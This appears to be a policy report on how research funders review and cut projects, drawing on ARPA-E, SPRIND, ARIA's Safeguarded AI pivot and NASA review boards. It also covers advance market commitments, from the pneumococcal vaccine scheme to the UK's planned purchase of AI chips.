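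Being able to stop a project later can let a funder take more risk when choosing what to fund. Almost half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had simply chosen the applications with the best reviewer scores. Among applications with the same average score, directors were more likely to pick those on which reviewers disagreed. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that public research funding can be more productive when funders accept more risk at the start and then manage projects actively. But a funder that deliberately takes risks and stops only 6% of its projects has either rescued many of them or let some run too long.

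ARPA-E's budgeting may partly explain the low figure. Because its future budgets are uncertain, the agency sets aside the full cost of each project in the first year, so a director who lets a weak project continue does not take money from a stronger team waiting for its next stage. SPRIND's jury will take money from stronger teams if it lets weak ones continue, and it will stop at least 40% of its teams after seven months.

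SPRIND's cuts may come too early for the research it wants. The National Academies cited work by the economist Gustavo Manso, who found that strict rules for ending projects suit gradual improvement of a known technology, while the search for a new one requires tolerance of early failure and a long time horizon. But if SPRIND never cut a team, its €125 million would give each of the ten only €12.5 million over two years. It has chosen to give each of three teams more than twice that, which is reasonable only if the early reviews are informative.

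A funder can get a second opinion on its decisions by seeing which projects other funders take up. ARPA-E supported 15 projects on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, and another office in the Department of Energy later examined the results and funded three of the projects. That office's staff had not chosen the original projects, so they had less reason to defend them. But the office also had its own priorities, so the other 12 projects were not necessarily failures.

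### Why ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI

A review can also change the plan of a whole programme, even when no team has failed. ARIA did this with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees of safety. In the original plan, some teams would build tools for modelling systems and checking proofs, others would develop AI that could use those tools, and a third group would apply the results to physical systems such as energy networks.

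In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had cancelled the competition to choose a team for the second part, shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme director, wrote that frontier models had improved faster over the previous year than he had expected. He thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the new team was meant to develop, and that he would probably have selected nobody. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call.

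ARIA then dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. It said this part of the programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that advances in AI had disproved the assumption. Existing first-phase projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few that had made exceptional progress might receive extensions.

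In May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann published *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan confirming that £18 million had moved from training AI models to building tools. The original plan aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. Ammann attributed the change partly to the speed of AI progress and partly to timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach becoming less likely. The programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient.

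Dalrymple's main published evidence was METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The measure is unreliable above 16 hours, but this does not undermine his decision, because he needed to know only that progress was faster than expected, and results for four or five models in a row had suggested this. He also inferred that models improving at software tasks would acquire the specialised abilities his programme needed. That inference went further beyond the evidence, and a board of outside experts could have questioned it. According to ARIA, the four people involved in the decision all worked for the agency, which helps explain why it was so quick.

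If ARIA had chosen a team and then waited for a scheduled review, it would have had to break up a new research group or pay for work it no longer wanted. Stopping when it did avoided this, but applicants lost the time they had spent preparing proposals.

SPRIND's teams could face the same problem, because a large improvement in mainstream AI might make several of their ideas unnecessary at once. The jury would miss this if it checked only whether each team had met its milestones. It could start each review by asking whether the assumptions behind the programme still hold. ARIA could redirect the £18 million because it had earmarked the money but not yet awarded it, whereas SPRIND plans to commit €48 million to second-stage teams as soon as the first review ends.

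## How boards find and report what is holding research up

When a team misses a milestone, the board has to work out whether the idea is failing or something else is blocking the work. Suppose there is an even chance that a team's idea is sound. With everything it needs, the team would meet its milestone 80% of the time if the idea is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't. If the team misses, the chance that the idea is sound falls to

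0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 22%

But if the team's processors arrived six months late, it would have missed the milestone either way, and the chance is still 50%.

A team whose processors arrive late may still have a bad idea. To judge the idea, the board can look at what the team achieved with the equipment it had and at how other teams coped with the same shortage.

### Common impediments

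AI research programmes run into several kinds of impediment:

- **Computing power.** AISI offers Alignment Project teams cloud computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", which suggests that many university researchers could not otherwise run them.
- **Data.** In medical AI, SPRIND considers access to health data, its curation and a lack of structured collaboration to be Europe's central obstacles.
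- **Access to models.** Outside researchers usually cannot inspect the internal weights of leading commercial models, so a project that needs them depends on a company's cooperation.
- **Staff.** If a team has seven months before its first review and takes three to hire a key engineer, it has four months left for the work that engineer was meant to do.
- **Legal and operational support.** According to The Next Web, SPRIND believes that European researchers with good ideas often lack legal frameworks, company-building expertise and help with running machine-learning systems.
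- **Slow contracts and payment terms.** A small organisation may be unable to start work until the funder signs an agreement, or to continue until it pays.
- **Security rules.** Background checks can delay a new employee, and a company that tightens access to a model can interrupt an outside experiment.

A report about an obstacle is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A funder can speed up its own contracts, for example, but only a hospital can release its records. Some security rules exist for good reason, and the funder should allow time for those instead of trying to remove them.

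### NASA's Standing Review Boards

NASA has a detailed procedure for finding and reporting what is holding a project up. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA replaced its various review boards with a single Standing Review Board for each programme or project. The board usually has 12 to 16 participants and keeps the same core members until the project is ready to operate. NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023) makes the board purely advisory.

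Board members come from outside the project's management, and NASA screens them for conflicts of interest. Some may also serve on the project's internal review boards, but the chair may only observe. Reviews take place at set points in the project's life, including one before NASA commits to a cost and schedule and another before full-scale manufacturing begins. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The project opens its cost and schedule data to the board 100 days before the review. It delivers updated versions 60 and 20 days before.
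2. At the site review, project leaders present their progress and answer questions. A board member who thinks the project is neglecting a problem can submit a Request for Action.
3. The board classifies each weakness as an issue (a very significant threat), a concern (a lesser one) or an observation (little immediate threat). It recommends a remedy for every issue and concern it reports to senior managers.
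4. The chair briefs the project on the last day, so that it can correct mistakes of fact, and sends senior managers a one-page summary within 48 hours.
5. The project answers each Request for Action in writing. The request stays open until its author accepts the answer, and unresolved disagreements go to successively higher levels of management.
6. Senior managers decide whether the project may enter its next phase.

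The board has to consider "resources other than budget", such as staff and test facilities. A review is also meant to tell senior managers whether "externally-imposed impediments" are being removed, according to NASA's *Independent Review Process*. NASA's *Independent Life Cycle Review Process FAQs* (2007) notes that preparing for a review helps the project too, because it makes the team examine its progress as a whole.

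An AI funder would need a much faster version. SPRIND's first stage lasts about 210 days, so a team that opened its data 100 days before the review would do so just over halfway through the stage. NASA's boards are also normally inactive between reviews. If SPRIND's jury first learned in February that a team had been waiting for processors since September, it could not recover the lost time. A short monthly report on obstacles would let the funder act sooner.

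NASA lets a board raise an issue against another organisation whose failings threaten the project. This is especially useful in AI programmes, where the funder may itself be the cause of a delay. A good finding names the person who must act, sets a deadline and requires a reply. For example:

> The team has received 40% of the processor time the funder promised for 1 November. The funder's head of computing will supply the rest by 1 December or explain in writing why this is impossible. The jury will extend the deadline for the team's second milestone by the length of the delay.

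If the board had written only that "access to computing power remains a challenge", nobody would have had to do anything.

### Whether anyone acts on the findings

NASA does not always follow its own procedure. Auditors from its Office of Inspector General examined 72 reviews of 30 programmes and projects for *NASA’s Standing Review Board Practices* (2025). In 29 of the reviews, the one-page summary was late. In 53, the records were too poor to tell whether the project had delivered its data on time. In the auditors' survey, 47% of those who answered the question said that missing or late information had made a review worse.

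The audit has no count of the findings that led a project to change course, but it includes individual cases. The board for Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, had identified the schedule as the largest risk. The project then missed its 2022 launch date, mainly because flight software and testing were late. The spacecraft will reach the asteroid more than three years later than planned, and the mission's estimated cost has risen by almost 25%. A separate board that investigated the delay urged NASA to keep each technical request open until the Standing Review Board was satisfied with the solution.

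One survey respondent described project teams that closed a request because they believed the problem was under control, and later had large cost overruns. The handbook requires the request's author to accept the answer, which should prevent this, but most of the handbook is guidance that NASA headquarters cannot enforce.

Boards can also be too lenient. In February 2022, the board for OSAM-1, a satellite-refuelling mission, concluded that the project had met all the criteria for its design review, though it called the schedule aggressive. Two months later, NASA raised the project's budget from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion and delayed its launch. NASA cancelled the mission in 2024.

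The people involved still think the boards are valuable. In the survey, 73% said boards had found significant problems that projects had missed or played down, and that this had reduced the risk of serious delays and extra costs. But many of them had served on boards themselves, so they were partly judging their own work.

The audit is a good example of a reporting chain. The inspector general addressed 12 recommendations to named officials, and NASA answered each in writing. It agreed fully with 11 and promised to complete 10 of the 12 by March 2026 and the other two by July 2026. The inspector general will close a recommendation only after verifying the work. But several of the promised remedies, including the one for late data, consist of new guidance in the handbook. Of the 57 people who commented on the handbook in the survey, 19 had never seen it, and some of those had never heard of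 it.

### How AISI changed its payment terms

In 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found and removed an obstacle it had created for researchers. That March, it launched the Challenge Fund, which supports research on AI safety and security. Under the original terms, set out in *AISI Challenge Fund*, researchers were paid only after they had finished their project and AISI had approved the final report. A team whose project cost £10,000 a month for a year would have had to find £120,000 before receiving any money.

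Applicants complained, and three months after the launch the AI Security Institute (AISI) switched to monthly payments in arrears. AISI said in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that the change would ease cash-flow problems, particularly for smaller organisations. The team in the example would now need to cover only a month or so of costs at a time. AISI also published clearer guidance on which costs it would pay. Its later terms cut the wait for a shortlisting decision from up to 12 weeks to between two and four, and the wait for a final decision from up to 12 weeks to four.

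Payment on completion protects public money, since the funder pays nothing for work it never receives. Monthly payment reduces that protection but lets poorer teams take part. The Alignment Project used monthly payments from the start and allowed for an advance in exceptional cases.

A board that reviewed only funded teams would probably have missed this problem, because the organisations it hurt most could not afford to become funded teams. To find problems like this, a funder has to ask people who withdrew or never applied.

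### Why teams hide trouble

A team has an obvious reason not to report a problem to the people who control its money. Suppose it has a 55% chance of passing the next review if it says nothing. If it reports the problem and the funder solves it, the chance rises to 80%. If the funder fails to solve it, the chance falls to 20%, because the jury now knows about it. With q as the chance that the funder solves the problem, the team gains from speaking up only if

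0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.55

This requires q to be above 58%. If a more forgiving jury gave a team with an unsolved problem a 40% chance of passing, q would only need to be above about 38%. A funder can therefore encourage honesty by solving more of the problems teams report, or by penalising teams less for reporting them. It can also make staying silent less attractive by looking for problems itself.

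AISI's payment terms make it a little easier for teams to report problems. Monthly payments in the Alignment Project depend on teams submitting milestone reports, so a team can describe a bad month without automatically losing that month's money.

If the funder excuses teams that were held up by impediments, a team with a failing idea will look for an impediment to blame. The funder could refuse to accept an impediment as an excuse unless the team reported it within, say, two weeks of discovering it. It could also check the claim against other records, such as the overview of each team's use of resources that SPRIND requires at the end of the first stage. If a team says it could not get processors but has spent its whole computing budget, the jury should ask where the money went.

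Teams often play down problems without lying about them. One respondent to NASA's survey thought a project had known about its problems but "downplayed" them to proceed, and added that finding them had not taken much detective work. In an article for NASA (2013), two people who worked on the rules NASA adopted after the *Columbia* disaster recalled that they wanted reviews to be "collaborative and constructive, rather than adversarial". A friendly review may make teams more willing to talk, but board members still have to ask direct questions.

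A board can also play down or omit problems it has heard about. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that 5 of 23 board chairs had felt pressure to change a report, most often to soften its language or its scores. Seven of 111 members said their own chair had pressed them to change a score or drop a Request for Action. These numbers are small, but the risk is greatest when the funder has caused the impediment, because the board's report then criticises the people who receive it.

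### Separating advisers from judges

A team may be more honest with an adviser who has no vote on its funding. The Alignment Project's research sponsors do not sit on its final panel, so an applicant can admit to her sponsor that part of the plan is weak and get help fixing it before the panel sees the plan. The separation is less clear once the project starts, because AISI may then invite sponsors to check-in meetings and reviews of the work.

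SPRIND's jury judges the teams and also advises them. SPRIND says its members give the teams "critical guidance" on strategy and technology. If a juror persuades a team to change its method and the new method fails, she has to judge the result of her own advice. She might excuse the failure, or blame the team for carrying out her idea badly. Teams may also follow a juror's suggestions mainly to win her vote.

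Having the same people advise and judge teams, as SPRIND does, also has advantages. Few people understand the most advanced AI research well enough to do either job, and two separate groups would need more of them. A juror who has worked with a team is also more likely to know whether it is being held up by a failing idea or by late processors. If the roles are separate, the adviser may know this while the judges do not.

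People at NASA disagree about a similar trade-off. In the inspector general's survey, 85% of respondents thought that extra meetings between boards and projects would improve reviews, but some worried that too much contact would burden projects and make board members less independent. Four of the six senior managers who answered a separate questionnaire did not think extra meetings would help.

SPRIND could keep most of the benefits of both arrangements by assigning each of its ten jurors to advise one team and letting only the other nine vote on that team. Before the vote, the adviser would give them a written list of the team's impediments, with dates, that the team had checked. She would not share the team's private doubts about its idea, so the other jurors would judge the idea from the evidence. This would matter more for SPRIND than for the Alignment Project, because the cuts at SPRIND's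 first review give every team a strong reason to hide trouble from anyone with a vote.

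## How an advance market commitment works

A firm that develops a product for one main customer loses bargaining power once it has spent the money. It cannot recover what it spent on research and factories, so it is better off accepting any price above the cost of making each unit than selling nothing. The customer can use this to force the price down, which economists call the hold-up problem. A firm that expects this may never start, even if the product would be worth far more than it would cost to develop.

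An advance market commitment deals with hold-up by settling the price before the firm invests. The buyer signs a binding contract or sets aside money that it cannot spend on anything else. If no firm produces a qualifying product, the buyer pays nothing.

### When a firm will invest

Suppose a firm must spend £80 million to develop a product, such as a vaccine or a chip of the kind the UK government has promised to buy, and has a 60% chance of success. If it succeeds, it can make 100,000 units for £1,000 each, and each is worth £3,000 to the buyer. Success would create £200 million of value. The expected value is therefore £120 million, so the project is worth its £80 million cost.

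Without a commitment, the firm and the buyer negotiate after the firm has spent its money. If they bargain equally well, they split the £2,000 gain on each unit and agree on a price of £2,000. The firm's expected margin is

0.6 × 100,000 × (£2,000 − £1,000) = £60 million

This is £20 million less than the development cost, so the firm stays out. To break even, it needs a price p for which

0.6 × 100,000 × (p − £1,000) = £80 million

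This gives p ≈ £2,333. If the buyer promises that price in advance, then on average the firm breaks even and the buyer gains £40 million. A real firm would want a higher price, because it has a 40% chance of losing its £80 million.

Later bargaining can also reduce the value of the promise to the firm. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, assume that the buyer must still agree to each purchase, so it can demand a lower price in return for releasing the subsidy. In the example, a £33 million subsidy on top of the £2,000 price would end the deadlock if the firm were certain to keep it all. If the firm expects to lose half of it in bargaining, the buyer has to set aside £67 million.

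A commitment has five main terms:

- The fund is the money the buyer sets aside. It may cover the whole price or only a subsidy on top of it.
- The subsidised price is what the firm receives for each unit while the fund lasts.
- The later price cap is the most the firm may charge once the fund has run out. Without a cap, a firm could use public money to develop a product and then charge a monopoly price for it.
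- The quantity is the number of units the buyer promises to buy or the firm promises to supply.
- The target specification is the performance a product must reach to qualify.

Scientists and engineers can write the specification, but the other terms depend on production costs and demand, so the buyer also needs economists and people who have run factories.

### When several firms may qualify

Now suppose that two such firms could enter, that their chances of success are independent, and that they share the order equally if both succeed. Each can expect to sell

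0.6 × (0.4 × 100,000 + 0.6 × 50,000) = 42,000 units

instead of 60,000. At £2,333 a unit, each firm's expected margin falls to £56 million, so both would lose money on average. A firm that expects a rival to enter may therefore stay out, and if both firms reason this way, the buyer gets nothing. The table shows the price needed to attract each number of firms.

| Firms that invest | Chance that at least one qualifies | Break-even price per unit | Buyer's expected spending |
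|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | £2,333 | £140 million |
| 2 | 84% | £2,905 | £244 million |
| 3 | 94% | £3,564 | £334 million |

The buyer ends up paying for every firm's research, including research that fails, because firms will not enter unless the price covers the risk of failure. A second firm costs the buyer another £104 million and raises the chance of success by 24 percentage points, so it is worth attracting only if success is worth more than £433 million. For a third firm, success would have to be worth more than £933 million. In the example, success is worth £300 million, so the buyer should attract only one firm.

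If the two firms are certain to succeed or fail together, the break-even price rises to £3,667 but the chance of success stays at 60%, so the buyer would pay more for competition without reducing the risk of failure.

### Products close to market and distant ones

The best design depends on how close the product is to market. For a product that is still far off, such as a vaccine against a disease that has none, the main aim is to persuade firms to start research. The total reward then matters most, and a simple subsidy on each unit can work well. For a product close to market, firms have already done most of the research, so the aim is to persuade them to build enough factories.

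Hold-up leads firms to build too little capacity. Suppose each dose of a vaccine costs $1 to make and another $1 in factory capacity. Every dose that the buyer values at more than $2 is worth supplying. But a firm that expects to keep only half of the gains from trade must recover its capacity costs from that half. Kremer and colleagues show that it behaves as if capacity cost twice as much, so it stops building once the next dose is worth less than $3 to the buyer.

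A subsidy from a fixed fund may do nothing to correct this. Suppose a $1.5 billion fund pays a single supplier an extra $3.50 per dose until the money runs out. A factory making 50 million doses a year would use up the fund in about eight and a half years, and one making 100 million would do so in half the time. Either way, the supplier would collect the same $1.5 billion. If the unspent money earns interest for the supplier, the supplier gains nothing by collecting sooner and has no reason to build the larger factory. Kremer and colleagues found that the same can be true with several competing suppliers.

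They recommend a supply commitment, in which each firm's share of the fund depends on how much it promises to supply. The larger factory then earns twice as much. A stricter version, called a forcing contract, pays the subsidy only if the firm supplies a stated quantity. In their model, this contract can raise capacity to the ideal level if the buyer can work out what that level is.

Products that are many years away are harder to specify. A vaccine might pass every test written ten years earlier and still be useless, for example if parents refuse it. Kremer and colleagues therefore suggest that the countries receiving a vaccine should pay a small part of the price. If a country doesn't want the vaccine, it will not pay, and the firm gets no subsidy. Kremer and colleagues call this a "kill switch" and argue that donors could not be trusted with it. If the money is locked away until a sale,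 a donor and a firm could both gain by trading a useless product and splitting the fund.

A buyer is also more likely to overpay for a product close to market, because by then the firm has a good idea of its production costs and the buyer does not. The buyer has to offer enough to satisfy a high-cost firm, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference. Years earlier, neither side knows what production will cost, so the firm has no such advantage. Kremer and colleagues found that a commitment to a distant product can therefore cost less, even though it also has to cover research.

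### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which had no vaccine. The first commitment targeted a product much closer to market. Pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year, mostly in poor countries. A vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and two that covered more strains were in late-stage trials. Gavi, the international alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, reports that an independent expert committee chose pneumococcal disease as the target.

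Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation launched the commitment in June 2009, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI Report* (2013). They had pledged $1.5 billion. The original plan was a subsidy on each dose, but a group of economists including Kremer, Levin and Snyder recommended a supply commitment instead.

Each manufacturer had to promise a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the fund equal to its share of the 200 million doses a year that countries were expected to need. In an example from Gavi's *How it works*, a firm that offers 50 million doses a year earns a quarter of the fund, or $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses. The firm therefore receives $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later, an average of $4.25.

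The $1.5 billion covered only the subsidy on top of the basic price. Gavi and the recipient countries paid the basic price, which would have come to as much as $7 billion for 200 million doses a year over ten years. A funder that copied the scheme but budgeted only for the subsidy would quickly run out of money.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, bought the vaccines in several rounds. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. This left 70% of the fund for later rounds, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*. Both companies signed further contracts at the end of 2011. A third round brought the total to six agreements and lowered the long-term price for the first time, according to Market Bookshelf's *Advanced Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. By early 2020, the price had fallen to $2.90.

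A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in December 2019. Gavi awarded it $75 million of the $262 million left in the fund, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020). Its vaccine cost $2 a dose, which was 43% below the starting price according to Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC*.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, suggest that awarding the whole fund sooner, instead of holding some back for later rounds, might have protected more children in the early years. But they also suggest that the money held back may have helped to attract the Serum Institute. They warn that for a distant product, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first.

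### The experts who wrote the specification

The World Health Organization (WHO) assembled a committee of 14 experts to write the target specification. David Goldblatt, a vaccine researcher at University College London, chaired it, and its members included officials who ran immunisation programmes in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Jamaica. The specification had to be "demanding, yet realistic", according to Gavi's *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, and developers had to be able to measure every requirement.

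Most importantly, a vaccine had to cover the strains, or serotypes, that accounted for at least 60% of serious pneumococcal infections in the target region, and these had to include serotypes 1, 5 and 14. Other requirements reflected conditions in rural clinics. For example, the vaccine had to be a liquid, because health workers can make mistakes when mixing a powder, and it had to last two years in a refrigerator.

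The vaccine already on sale could not qualify because it did not cover serotypes 1 and 5. Both vaccines in late-stage trials covered all three required serotypes. The committee had good medical reasons to require these three, which were the most common serotypes in the countries concerned. But a single line in the specification excluded one of the three products, which shows why a manufacturer might try to influence the people writing it. Kremer and colleagues note that firms with a product close to market have the strongest incentive to lobby.

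After the commitment began, the rules allowed the specification to be relaxed but not tightened. A firm that had built its factory to meet the 60% requirement did not have to worry that the requirement would later rise to 70%.

### The Independent Assessment Committee

A separate group, the Independent Assessment Committee, decided whether each vaccine met the specification. Its members' expertise covered public health, vaccine manufacturing, economics and contract law. According to Gavi, another panel of experts chose them and checked them for conflicts of interest. The committee also ruled on disputes and on changes to the long-term price.

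The Independent Assessment Committee did some of its most useful work before manufacturers submitted any vaccines. In November 2008, it reviewed the draft specification just as researchers finished a new analysis of which serotypes cause disease. The committee asked WHO to examine the analysis's assumptions and delayed its approval until December. Gavi's *AMC Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Meeting* (2008) also records an agreement that later updates to the data would not change what manufacturers had to achieve. At the same meeting, the committee learned that one member, Walter Orenstein, had left because he was joining the Gates Foundation, one of the donors.

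Certifying a vaccine took two steps:

1. WHO checked its safety, the immune response it produced, its storage and its packaging as part of its normal approval process for vaccines that UN agencies buy.
2. The committee then checked five requirements specific to the commitment, which were the serotypes, the age group, the dosage schedule, the method of injection and the liquid formulation.

This division avoided repeating WHO's work and kept the committee's part short. Between 2010 and 2017, the committee unanimously approved all four applications from GSK and Pfizer. The last approval came one day after WHO's.

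The specification clearly required a new vaccine to produce an immune response no worse than that of a licensed one. But a pneumococcal vaccine acts against many serotypes and might do better on some and worse on others, so the committee agreed that WHO would still have to use its judgement.

The committee could not reject a vaccine for being poor value. In 2016, it considered a version of Pfizer's vaccine in four-dose vials, which should have been cheaper to make. Members were concerned that the price per dose was hardly lower than for single-dose vials. But the specification did not cover cost, and they approved the vaccine in a 43-minute meeting, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Committee (AMC) Independent Assessment Committee (IAC) Eligibility Determination Meeting* (2016). A buyer that wants the price to fall with production costs has to put this in the contract at the start.

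### The dispute over results and cost

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and suppliers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives by early 2020. Late starts, as well as supply, limited coverage. In 2015, 35% of children in the eligible countries received all three doses, short of a 40% goal, because Nigeria and Bangladesh had started late. India, by far the largest of these countries, did not begin until 2017.

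It is much harder to say how many of those lives the commitment saved, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

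This comparison uses only one other vaccine, and the two differed in more than how Gavi paid for them. WHO had strongly recommended pneumococcal vaccination before the commitment began, and a separate programme was already promoting it. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* found pneumococcal vaccine coverage three to four times as high as for two comparison vaccines at the same stage, but concluded that the commitment was not solely responsible. Kremer and his co-authors had also helped to design the commitment, so they were partly judging their own work.

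The commitment's effect on research is less disputed. A later evaluation for Gavi found no evidence that the commitment accelerated the development of new vaccines, though it did encourage multi-dose vials, which increased supply and lowered costs. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argued that this followed from choosing a disease for which a vaccine already existed but was too expensive for poor countries. The campaign accepted that the commitment had increased manufacturing capacity, as the theory predicts for a supply commitment to a product close to market. The pneumococcal vaccines therefore provide little evidence on whether such a commitment can prompt research that firms would not otherwise do.

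Critics also claimed that $3.50 a dose was too much. The economists who advised on the price had interviewed manufacturers and hired consultants but could not narrow down the cost of production. They preferred to risk paying too much because that would only waste some of the donors' money, whereas children would die if the price were so low that firms refused to take part. Kremer and colleagues calculated that $3.50 was a better choice than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk of refusal, though the 4% figure depends on what else donors could do with the savings.

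This is a good argument for some margin of safety, but not for any particular price. Kremer and colleagues concluded that at least one of the two firms would probably have accepted less, because both stayed when the price fell to $2.90 and one probably had much lower costs than the other. At 160 million doses a year, each unnecessary dollar per dose would cost $160 million annually. The Serum Institute's $2 price is weaker evidence of overpayment, since its vaccine arrived a decade later, was somewhat cheaper to make and had received substantial research funding. Outside the scheme, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose.

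### Frontier's carbon-removal purchases

Frontier, a group of corporate buyers founded in 2022 by Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, calls its programme an advance market commitment but runs it differently. Its founders promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide permanently from the air. At the time, the available methods were expensive and companies had removed very little, so the goal was further off than the pneumococcal vaccine had been.

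Frontier publishes criteria, invites applications and chooses its suppliers, rather than offering a fixed price to every firm that qualifies. For example, the carbon must stay out of the air for more than 1,000 years, and the method must have a plausible route to costing less than $100 a tonne. Outside scientists review the applications, and Frontier uses their advice to decide what to buy.

Frontier offers two kinds of contract. It pays young companies in advance for small purchases, which work much like research grants. More established companies can get an offtake agreement, under which Frontier pays an agreed price once they have removed the carbon. In 2023, Frontier agreed to pay Charm Industrial $53 million to remove 112,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by turning plant waste into oil and pumping it underground. That is about $470 a tonne, nearly five times the long-term target.

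The outside scientists therefore have a different job from the Independent Assessment Committee. They forecast whether a method could work cheaply on a large scale, so the evidence on how unreliable reviewers can be applies much more to them than to a committee checking whether a vaccine contains serotype 5. Frontier can also refuse a company that meets all its criteria, so a company has no guaranteed buyer until it signs an offtake agreement, and any money it spends before then is still exposed to hold-up. But the freedom to refuse companies lets Frontier spread its purchases across different methods.

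### Operation Warp Speed

The US government combined a parallel programme with advance purchases in Operation Warp Speed, which it launched in May 2020 to develop Covid-19 vaccines. It backed six main candidates, two using each of three technologies, to guard against the failure of any one technology or company.

Most of the companies received money for trials and factories as well as orders for doses, so they could start production before they knew whether their vaccines worked, at the risk of throwing the doses away. Pfizer paid for its own development and accepted only an advance order. The government promised it about $2 billion for 100 million doses, or roughly $20 each, if regulators authorised the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues compare this to a forcing contract, because payment depended on a stated quantity, and note that Pfizer signed while it still had much left to invest.

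The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, announced in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least 50% of people who received it. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine that December and Moderna's a week later. Both used messenger RNA, which no authorised vaccine had used before. The FDA eventually authorised four of the six candidates. The results came quickly, but the urgency of the pandemic and the large sums involved make it hard to tell how much the form of the contracts contributed.

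Experts did different jobs in the three programmes.

| Programme | Writing the specification | Certifying the product | Picking suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccines | WHO's expert committee | WHO, then the Independent Assessment Committee | UNICEF, from eligible manufacturers |
| Frontier | Frontier's staff | Independent verifiers, who check how much carbon a company has removed | Frontier's staff, advised by outside scientists |
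| Operation Warp Speed | FDA | FDA, advised by an outside committee | The programme's leaders and scientific advisers |

People who choose a supplier have a reason to want its product to pass review, so a funder needs someone else to certify it. Peter Marks, a senior FDA official who helped plan Operation Warp Speed, left the programme in its first weeks and returned to the FDA, where his centre would review the vaccines.

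## Advance market commitments for AI chips and AI safety

In November 2025, the UK government announced a scheme to buy up to £100 million of AI chips, modelled on its purchases of Covid-19 vaccines. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025) reported in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector* that the government would guarantee payments to British start-ups whose inference chips met set performance standards. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, acknowledged that the sum "sounds small".

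### What the UK has promised

In its AI Hardware Plan of June 2026, the UK government raised its advance market commitment to £150 million. The money comes from the budget for a £750 million public supercomputer, due in 2030. According to DSIT, £250 million will go to other specialised chips through a later competition, and the remaining £350 million will cover established hardware, the data centre and its infrastructure. Chips bought under the commitment should be running by early 2028.

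Ministers have industrial aims as well as scientific ones. *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms* (Stan, 2026) described the purchases as a way to stop those firms leaving for the United States. The government also argues that young chip companies struggle to get past the prototype stage without a credible early customer.

Neither the Hardware Plan nor DSIT's July notice gives a performance threshold, a price per chip or a minimum order, and neither names the people who will assess the bids. The government planned to award the money in summer 2026, but DSIT does not appear to have announced a winner.

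In February 2026, more than two months after announcing the commitment, the government was still working out what form it should take. That month, DSIT approved spending £397,780 on two months of outside help because it lacked the staff to do the work itself. According to the Sovereign AI Unit's *Approval to Procure*, the contractor would help plan talks with chip companies, run workshops on "high level options" and support an outline business case due by 31 March.

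### How it differs from a true commitment

An advance market commitment protects firms from hold-up only if it is binding, open to every firm that qualifies, and fixed before they invest, and the UK scheme meets none of these conditions.

| Feature | Advance market commitment | UK chip scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The buyer is legally bound before firms invest | Binding only once DSIT signs a contract with a supplier |
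| Open | Every firm that meets the specification can sell | DSIT chooses who receives the money |
| Fixed in advance | Firms know the price and specification before development | The likely suppliers began work before the announcement |

A November letter from the UK Government (2025) made the money "subject to due diligence", so ministers could still have withdrawn it. A company that spent money relying on the announcement had no contract to enforce. Even now, a company could build an excellent chip but lose the competition and sell nothing.

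It is also unclear who can compete. The government promised in its press release to buy from "innovative startups and British firms", and RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) pointed out that this could mean one group or two. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* noted that DSIT had not guaranteed that the money would go to British chips. An American company such as Etched would want to know whether it is eligible before preparing a bid.

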